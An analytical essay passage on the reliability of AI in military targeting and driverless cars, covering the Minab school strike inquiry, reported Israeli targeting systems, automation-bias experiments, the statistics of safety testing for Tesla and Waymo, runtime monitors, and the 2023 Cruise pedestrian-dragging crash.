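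Attacking forces have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) points out, and this duty applies whatever tools they use. A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed in this duty and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires to convict. The Pentagon declined to comment on the finding.

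Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express. Nothing published contradicts him. A person approved the strike on the school, but that approval did not protect the school because it was based on wrong information.

The outside general who led the Pentagon's inquiry submitted his findings in April 2026. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that a US official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to withhold the report at least until after the elections, while both houses of Congress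 were working on provisions to force its release. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru wrote that the causes of the strike had still not been named. The public therefore knows about the inquiry only through unnamed officials, who chose what to disclose.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. That is one every 86 seconds, which is how fast the weapons arrived, not how long anyone had to review each target. Staff had worked on many of the targets beforehand. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of months and in some cases years of planning, as The Washington Times (2026) reports.

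The average time available for each target at one stage of review is

number of reviewers × hours each one works / number of targets

Four lawyers working 12 hours a day for five days would have 240 hours in total, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Forty imagery specialists on the same schedule would have almost two and a half hours for each. The real staffing figures are not public, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for Iran.

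Even if analysts gave targets ample attention on average, they could have given the Minab site almost none. Aydogan reports that they updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites like the school largely unverified. Caine's years of planning do not show that the site's record was current, because a target that has been on a list for years may also have a record that is years old.

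### Lavender and the Gospel

The error in Minab involved a building that people had classified by hand. The claims about Israeli software in Gaza also involve individual people, whom a machine-learning component reportedly scored.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, on a system named Lavender. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then searched for people with similar habits, such as belonging to the same messaging groups or often changing phones. According to the officers, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

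The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred marked people, found about 90 per cent correctly identified, and then let staff treat the list much like an order. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked had little or no connection with the armed groups. What counted as "correctly identified" also depended on the score that the army required. One officer said that the number of people marked rose and fell with that score. Another said that the training data had included some employees of the Hamas-run security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A classifier trained on such people will tend to mark others like them.

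One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check could show that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not that the target was a policeman, a militant's relative or somebody with the same name as a militant.

The Gospel, by contrast, recommends buildings. There is firmer evidence that it exists, because the army has described it publicly. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the software had produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with the roughly 50 a year that the air force had previously produced in Gaza. In November 2023 the army said that its aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is much less reassuring if the analyst sees the recommendation first and looks for reasons to agree than if the analyst reaches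 a conclusion before seeing it.

The army rejected the main claims about Lavender. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. But in a 2023 talk, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, described software that started from known militants and searched for people who resembled them. His description makes it harder to accept the army's statement that it does not use AI to identify militants, though he also said that humans made the decisions.

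Six officers described the same practice in detail, so the existence of a system that scored people seems well supported. But no outsider has examined the software or the records of its use, and the officers may have seen only part of the process. The figures of 90 per cent and 20 seconds depend on a few unnamed witnesses, which is too little evidence to apply them to the whole army or the whole war.

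### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both mistakes among student volunteers in a simulated flight task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed more of the events that it failed to report than students who had no aid. Some also followed the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it. If the Pentagon's investigators are right, the staff who waited for Maven to flag old records overlooked a problem because the software did not point it out.

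Such trust does harm when analysts stop checking records and the software catches fewer errors than they did. Suppose analysts working alone catch 70 per cent of outdated records, and a new software check catches 60 per cent. If both check the records and their errors are independent, together they catch 88 per cent. If the analysts stop checking because the software now does it, the figure falls to 60 per cent, lower than before the software was introduced. The same danger applies to the functions that Palantir added after Minab.

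In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They recruited 9,000 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After they gave a first answer, some received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how thoroughly they said the AI system had been tested, and measured how often participants changed their answers.

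People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own ability and the description of the adviser also affected how much they relied on the advice. People with a little knowledge are the worrying group for a military that is introducing Maven to all its branches within months, because a short course may produce exactly that level of knowledge. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to levels of knowledge at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the pattern, and the experiment does not show that training causes overreliance.

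Changing an answer to match the software's can be reasonable. If a person identifies 70 per cent of aircraft correctly and the software 90 per cent, following the software every time is sensible, even though it will be wrong one time in ten. It is a mistake to follow the software when the person has better information or the software is unreliable.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested the second case in 2024. Participants saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, killed in drone strikes, but participants still knew that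 nobody would die.

None of these participants was a targeting officer. Research on serving officers consists largely of surveys, such as those by Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, who has asked American officers how much they would trust AI-enabled weapons. Survey answers are a poor guide to how an officer will act after reviewing dozens of files on a night shift.

Real staffs differ from the volunteers in ways that could make them more or less likely to defer to the software. Officers have training, colleagues and legal responsibility, and they often have hours to decide, while the volunteers had seconds. But officers also use the same software every day, see it work, and have superiors waiting for a list. The Patriot crews of 2003 had training and responsibility too, and still trusted false classifications. The experiments show that ordinary people can defer to worthless advice even when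 they believe the exercise is about people's lives, but we cannot use them to calculate an error rate for Central Command.

An armed force could measure that rate itself by planting outdated records in the target lists for an exercise and counting how many its staff catch, first with the software and then without it. To reproduce the conditions before Minab, it would have to give them a thousand targets and only a few days.

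## How much testing can prove

Suppose an armed force plants 30 outdated records in an exercise and its staff catch every one. They might still miss one record in ten in the long run, because staff with that miss rate would catch all 30 about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). A test without failures always leaves some failure rate that it cannot exclude, and the size of that rate depends on the number of trials, which for driverless cars is the number of miles driven.

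### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and suppose that it is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

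By what statisticians call the rule of three, a million miles without an injury puts the upper bound on the injury rate at about three per million miles, with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but a million miles is too few to show that.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive, without a single death,

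n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance. If one person died during the test, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7, and the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, and roughly 96 people would die.

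### Tesla's record without injuries

Tesla reports no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the figures from the company's Robotaxi Safety Report, which covers trips without an employee aboard from 22 January to 18 October 2026. The mileages for the six cities total 3,112,541. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / 3.11, or about 0.96 injury crashes per million miles.

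Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, or about 2.9 per million miles. If the two counts are comparable, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had about one chance in 9,000 of having no injury crashes (e^(−9.1)). Tesla also reports that its cars hit no pedestrians or cyclists, but it estimates that human drivers would have hit only 0.52. A human-driven fleet would therefore have had about a 59 per cent chance of hitting none, so this result is very weak evidence.

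An earlier claim, from July, was weaker still. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports Tesla's announcement of 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident. At Tesla's own estimate of the human rate, human drivers would have a one in three chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

Tesla's injury count also includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, sending someone to hospital. Including that crash raises the upper bound to about 1.5 per million miles. Tesla's comparison is fair only if its estimate for human drivers also leaves out crashes of this kind.

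Low speeds limit the comparison further. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 federal crash reports for Tesla's robotaxi service, some of them with a safety monitor aboard. None of the crashes happened on a highway, and the median speed before impact was 1 mph. Tesla keeps its driverless cars on slow surface streets within fixed areas. A car at 60 mph has four times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30, so a clean record on neighbourhood streets is weak evidence of safety on highways. Comparing these cars with human drivers whose mileage includes highways could mislead in either direction, because highways have fewer crashes per mile but more severe ones.

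Fortune (2026) cites a seemingly contradictory estimate by the news site Electrek of one Tesla robotaxi crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate that Tesla gives for human drivers. This estimate and the earlier figure can both be right, because Electrek's includes cars that backed into objects at 1 or 2 mph, which a human driver might never report. Neither figure counts dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. For example, NHTSA is looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools without any collision, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

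### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo has driven almost 90 times as far as Tesla without anyone at the wheel. On its safety data site, Waymo compares its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with human driving on surface streets in the same counties. The human crash rates come from police crash records and state mileage estimates. Human drivers crash more often in dense districts, so Waymo weights the benchmark towards the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. The comparison includes all crashes, whoever was at fault.

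The main outside study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The table gives its results alongside those of Waymo's own study. The expected and actual numbers for Waymo's study are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The intervals come from a standard calculation for counts of rare events that treats the human rate as exact.

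| Study | Outcome | Crashes expected at human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| IIHS | Serious enough to report to the police | 200 | 64 | 68% (59 to 75) |

The intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark or in the choice of crashes. IIHS had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and it kept 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' cars. If it was too strict, and should have counted 100 Waymo crashes instead of 64, the reduction would be 50 per cent, which is still large but well outside the interval.

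The two studies differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap must come from counting different outcomes, since IIHS also found a larger reduction for injury crashes (81 per cent across all cities) than for all crashes. Part may come from Waymo's weighting by district. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 for Phoenix. The weighting is reasonable in principle, because a car that drives downtown meets more hazards than one in the suburbs, but it makes the result depend on a model of where people drive.

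Waymo's employees published an earlier version of the company's analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human drivers of recent models. The second comparison removes most of the advantage that Waymo gets from running new cars.

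The data also help to interpret the rear-end crashes that Cummings attributes to phantom braking. Such crashes make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and only about 17 per cent of those in the human benchmark, but Waymo had 88 of them where human drivers would have had 169. Their share is large mainly because other kinds of crash, such as collisions at junctions, have fallen much further. Some of the 88 may still have followed needless braking.

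### Objections to the comparison

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, says that comparing Waymo's cars with human driving in general is unfair because the cars have driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) includes this objection and several others. Waymo's study largely avoids Liu's objection by leaving freeways out of the human benchmark, but it therefore provides no evidence about freeways. It also does not adjust for the time of day, because the state mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

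Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that robotaxis sometimes travel empty, so they would injure fewer occupants than ordinary taxis even if they crashed just as often. A robotaxi that carries one passenger for half its miles and nobody for the rest averages 0.5 occupants, while a taxi with a driver and the same passenger use averages 1.5. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. That is a good answer, and the large reductions for pedestrians (93 per cent) and cyclists (86 per cent) support it.

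Fatal crashes are so rare that even 127 million miles of driving cannot show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than human drivers. Over that distance, its cars were involved in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this is a worse rate than the average American driver's, which is roughly one death per 80 million miles. But with only two events, the 95 per cent interval runs from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 525 million. Waymo's cars could be more than four times as deadly as human drivers or less than a sixth as deadly. Raifman and Waymo both agree that the distance is too short to tell.

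Waymo's mileage has since almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would need more than eight years to reach 2 billion, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

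Cummings makes the most sweeping objection. She writes that no company operates an actual self-driving car, because all of them need remote staff to interpret scenes or take control, so any claim that AI drives better than humans is false. She is right that the crash rates reflect software and remote staff working together. But remote staff are too slow to intervene in an emergency, so they can hardly account for Waymo's 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. The software, sensors and cautious driving rules are the likelier cause.

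Remote staff matter more when a car is stuck. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce, de fapt, mașinile* (2026) describes five crashes in which an employee was driving a Tesla robotaxi remotely, including one in which the car touched a parked SUV at less than 1 mph. Tesla does not publish how often its staff take over, so outsiders cannot calculate whether five is a high number. Cummings's objection applies more strongly to weapons, because a drone beyond radio range has no remote assistant, and a good record achieved with one would not apply to a drone operating alone.

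The companies also control much of the evidence. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash list so that others can repeat its calculations, but even IIHS had to rely on the company's mileage figures. Waymo's competitors do not have to disclose their mileage, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. Liu would prefer designed experiments in which researchers control the weather and the road. These would give cleaner comparisons in chosen situations but cover far fewer miles.

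### New software and new cities

The rule of three assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every mile. Changing a fleet's software every few weeks breaks this assumption. Koopman told Zipper that a bad update could turn a safe car into a dangerous one overnight, and that companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes.

Waymo's crash record supports his worry. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week and have had about 0.011 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or an expected 0.04 in an ordinary week. If an update made the cars ten times as dangerous, the expected number for the first week would be 0.44. The chance of no such crash that week would be nearly two in three, and the total over 271 million miles would barely change.

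However, starting again from zero would throw away too much evidence. Suppose Waymo released new software every four weeks and counted only the miles since the last release. Even with no serious crashes in those 16 million miles, the upper bound on the serious crash rate would be 0.19 per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.21. The company would replace each version just as it had begun to show that it was no worse than a human driver. Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so some of the old evidence should still count, but there is no agreed method for deciding how much. Injury figures can also miss a bad update. They missed the release that led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses, because nobody was hurt.

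Tesla is planning a bigger change with version 15 of its driving software. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) describes it as having roughly ten times as many parameters, or internal weights, as earlier versions. It is also supposed to let the robotaxis run all night instead of stopping at 10 p.m. If so, both the software and the driving conditions will differ from those behind most of the 3.11 million miles.

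Moving to a new city is a form of distribution shift. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, meaning its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, Atlanta's drivers would have had 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and about 15 per cent of human-driven fleets would have had none. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate. In Los Angeles, where Waymo also had none in 67 million miles, the bound is 0.045, below the human rate of 0.15. The Atlanta result proves little on its own, so an engineer who trusts it must assume that what the cars learned in Los Angeles also works in Atlanta. That assumption would be much weaker for a city with heavy snow, because none of Waymo's figures include any.

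### What simulation adds

Developers can test a new version of the driving software in a simulator before it reaches the road. They can replay every near miss in the company's records, move a pedestrian half a metre, add glare, and run the scene thousands of times. A dangerous situation that occurs once in 10 million miles of driving can appear every few seconds in the simulator.

Turning these results into a crash rate takes two more pieces of information. The rate per mile is a sum over all situations i,

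crash rate = Σ f_i × c_i

where f_i is how often the situation occurs per mile and c_i is the chance that the car crashes in it. Simulation estimates c_i, provided that the simulated sensors and people behave like real ones. The frequencies f_i have to come from real roads. The list of situations also has to be complete, and no number of simulated miles can reveal a situation that nobody put in. A billion simulated miles are therefore not a billion independent trials in the sense of the rule of three.

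Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, illustrates the difference. The company replaced human drivers in those crashes with its software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent. The first result is less informative, because software that does not drink or speed will usually avoid a crash that a drunk or speeding driver caused. The study also started from crashes involving human drivers, so it could not count crashes that only the software would cause, such as driving into floodwater.

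Cummings argues that simulation alone cannot make an AI system that learns from data ready for use. Uber, for example, foresaw the problem of false detections, but it could hardly have measured how drivers behind its cars would respond without putting cars in front of real drivers.

### Testing weapons

Weapons testing has no equivalent of the miles a vehicle drives. A developer can count test shots, but each is expensive, and 30 successes in a row still leave an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the failure rate. That bound assumes the trials are independent. Thirty attacks on the same old tank, on the same dry range, provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one trial than of 30.

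Test shots also measure the wrong thing if the main danger is that the weapon will attack the wrong object. To measure that risk, each harmless object that the weapon sees and should ignore counts as a trial. To show that an air-defence system mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in a million for a missile, a tester would need three million independent observations without an error. No live exercise can provide that many, but recorded radar data might. An army can run new recognition software on recordings from ordinary days, with no weapon attached, and count the false alarms.

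Recordings cannot show what an enemy will do next. Opponents change their camouflage to exploit a detector's weaknesses, so a failure that was rare in the tests can become usual. A weapon's test results therefore go out of date even if its developers never change the software.

Secrecy makes the evidence harder to check. Armed forces seldom publish test results, partly for good reason, since a list of a detector's failures would help an enemy defeat it. The public knows how badly the US Air Force's experimental targeting program performed only because a general mentioned it. Combat also provides evidence, but a drone that explodes usually destroys its own records, and the attackers often cannot visit the site to see what they hit.

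Independent testers inside government are the main substitute for public scrutiny. Cummings writes that the US government has significantly reduced its AI testing and evaluation workforce. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reduced to 46 people, about half the previous number. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth argued that some of its work was redundant. The armed services do have their own testers, but those testers work for the organisations that want the weapons. The Pentagon made the cuts shortly before it began to push autonomous systems into service faster.

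Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI. She concedes that ranges are expensive and suggests that companies share the cost. She also wants the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to agree on specific test protocols, rather than general principles, and to give one another access to the facilities. She bases her argument on driverless cars, whose unexpected failures emerged on real roads.

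That evidence supports her case against relying on simulation more than it supports the case for ranges. Carmakers had private test tracks for years, and by her own account the worst surprises came afterwards, in public traffic. To do better, a range would have to be much less orderly than a test track, with civilian vehicles mixed with military ones, jamming, bad weather, and an opposing team that can change its decoys between runs. Such a range could reveal failures in a few runs, because a single attack on a mock ambulance is enough to show that a weapon makes that mistake. Showing that a failure is rare would take hundreds or thousands of varied runs. Sharing the results would be harder than sharing the site, since even allies may not want one another to know which decoys work.

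## Runtime monitors and fallback manoeuvres

Engineers cannot practically test a learned component enough to show that it almost never fails, so they also use runtime monitors to limit the harm when it fails. They can check these monitors more thoroughly than the component itself.

### How a monitor takes control

A runtime monitor measures a quantity such as the distance to the nearest object ahead. A switching rule sets the reading at which control passes from the learned component to a fallback controller, which carries out a prepared manoeuvre, usually braking. If these parts always worked, even a very unreliable learned component would cause nothing worse than frequent sudden stops.

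A monitor has to trigger the fallback manoeuvre early enough for it to succeed. If a car needs 14 metres to stop, a monitor that triggers braking 10 metres from an obstacle helps little, but one that triggers it at 60 metres would make the car brake constantly in town.

Most driverless cars have several fallbacks. A filing by Cruise (2024), the former robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, describes five grades of fault. After the mildest faults, the car finished its shift. After more serious ones, it pulled over at a safe place, and if it lost its main driving system completely, it stopped quickly in its lane. Stopping in the lane requires much less of the remaining equipment than pulling over, because the car doesn't have to find a clear path.

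### Trusting the learned part or guarding it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two ways to gain confidence in a system with learned parts. Developers can use better training data, analysis and tests to try to show that the learned component itself behaves well. Or they can assume as little about it as possible and rely on guards, which check its behaviour and step in when a check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards guards because strong assurance requires a near-complete understanding of the critical parts, and nobody has that understanding of a large neural network.

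Understanding a part also makes its tests more informative. If engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours of testing without a failure give it roughly an even chance of running another n hours without one. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if engineers already have strong grounds to believe the design contains no dangerous faults, the same test makes another 10n hours without a failure likely. This is a good reason to make safety depend most on a part that people can understand.

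Guarding works well for an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside an assigned block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the learned component commands. The same approach works for a shuttle bus on its own track. But on a public road, a guard needs the positions of other road users, and it often gets them from the same learned perception system as the planner. If that system fails to detect a road user, the guard can't react to them either.

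A simple emergency brake avoids this problem by using its own radar or lidar readings. Volvo's factory-fitted brake did well in the simulations of the Tempe crash. But such brakes act abruptly, can raise false alarms and deal mainly with obstacles ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current versions helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions.

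Another option is to give the guard a second learned perception system with different sensors or training. If each system missed one hazard in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss only one in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation naive, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

They prefer a layered arrangement borrowed from nuclear power. A plant has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that brings it back within safe bounds, and a simple, thoroughly checked shutdown system. A car could similarly have a learned driving system, a separate learned safety system and a basic emergency brake. The learned safety system would be useful even if nobody could prove much about it, because it would leave fewer hazards for the brake to handle. But the strong guarantee would cover only the hazards that the brake can detect and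 prevent.

### A safe following distance

The best-known rules for such a guard come from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its basic rule gives the minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

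Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and t the rear car's response time. The rear car might still accelerate during that time, at a rate of up to a, and it then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. (If d comes out negative, the minimum gap is zero.)

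For two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared,

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

That is a little over two seconds of driving, close to the two-second gap many driving instructors teach. When the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking at b_min or harder within its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, a car that always does this never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies models of the rule, including one for cars driving towards each other.

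The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the front car brakes at 9 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, it stops almost 3 metres sooner, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 17 km/h. If a designer assumed that the front car might stop instantly, the gap would grow to 68 metres and traffic would hardly flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values because they determine how much risk a car may take.

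The rule cannot protect anyone the car has not detected, because the formula needs that person's speed and distance. Late detection is also a problem, because the proof assumes that the car starts from a safe gap. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second first detects a person standing in the road 30 metres ahead. With v_f = 0 the safe distance is 68 metres, so the car is already too close. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the person at 32 km/h without having broken the rule.

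Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately. They propose at least two independent ways of detecting each object, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one death per billion hours. By a rough calculation, two systems that each make a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours would both make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours, if their errors were independent. Checking each system separately would take about 95,000 hours without an error, by the rule of three. But if even 1 per cent of one system's errors coincide with the other's, perhaps because of fog, the joint rate is about 300 times the target. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testing cannot feasibly confirm independence.

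### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether an image resembles the training data, and make the car slow down or request help if it does not. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple test that flags an input as suspicious if the network's highest confidence score is low.

This test can miss inputs that fit none of the labels. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 give a top confidence of 0.84, but so do scores of 1, −1 and −2, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. In 2020 Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed using the total strength of the scores as well:

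S = log Σ exp(z_j)

The stronger set gives S ≈ 4.2 and the weaker one S ≈ 1.2, so a threshold between them would flag the weaker set. Other detectors compare a network's internal activity with its activity on the training data. Bloomfield and Rushby are interested in perception systems that predict what the sensors should show next, because a large prediction error means the system may have misread the scene.

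In 2021, Robin Chan and colleagues published a benchmark with 100 test photographs of unexpected objects on or near roads, such as animals and unusual vehicles. They measured what share of ordinary pixels a detector wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95 per cent of the pixels on the unexpected objects. The simple confidence test wrongly flagged about 72 per cent. A network they had trained on street scenes, with separate everyday photographs standing in for unfamiliar inputs, wrongly flagged about 15 per cent. Later methods have reduced the figure to a few per cent.

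That is a large improvement, but 3 per cent of a two-megapixel image is still 60,000 pixels. Software can ignore scattered pixels and react only to clusters, though it may then miss a small, distant object. The base rate also matters, because every test photograph contained something strange, while almost every image from a real car is ordinary.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can also raise false alarms and miss real errors. It may flag a harmless bus because of a new advertisement, and give no warning when the detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary coat. Slowing down is therefore a better response to most of these alarms than an emergency stop, because it causes little disruption if the alarm is false and gives the car more time if it is real.

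### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco walked into a crosswalk against the pedestrian signal as two cars set off on a green light. One was an empty Cruise robotaxi and the other was a Nissan with a human driver, in the lane to the robotaxi's left. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and then fled.

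The times below are from a report by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, and form part of Cruise's filing.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It stops |
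| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. After the collision, it could no longer track her reliably and detected only "occupied space" ahead. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only if it had begun to brake as soon as she landed in its lane, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) describes the firm as known for working with defendants.

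Koopman (2024) points out in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A careful driver would have slowed down, which would have left more room when she came back into the lane. Cummings's claim that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead is too strong. At that point, by Exponent's timeline, the woman had been in the crosswalk for less than a second.

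The robotaxi's sensors detected the collision. To choose a fallback, the software also had to determine which part of the car had made contact, which it did using the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The lidar sensors used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the location, and the car set off again with the woman underneath.

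Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car performed the manoeuvre its rules prescribed for the collision it had recorded. Recognising the woman as a pedestrian would not have changed the manoeuvre, because the rules already treated any unclassified object as a vulnerable person. The fallback failed because it relied on the same tracking that had just lost her.

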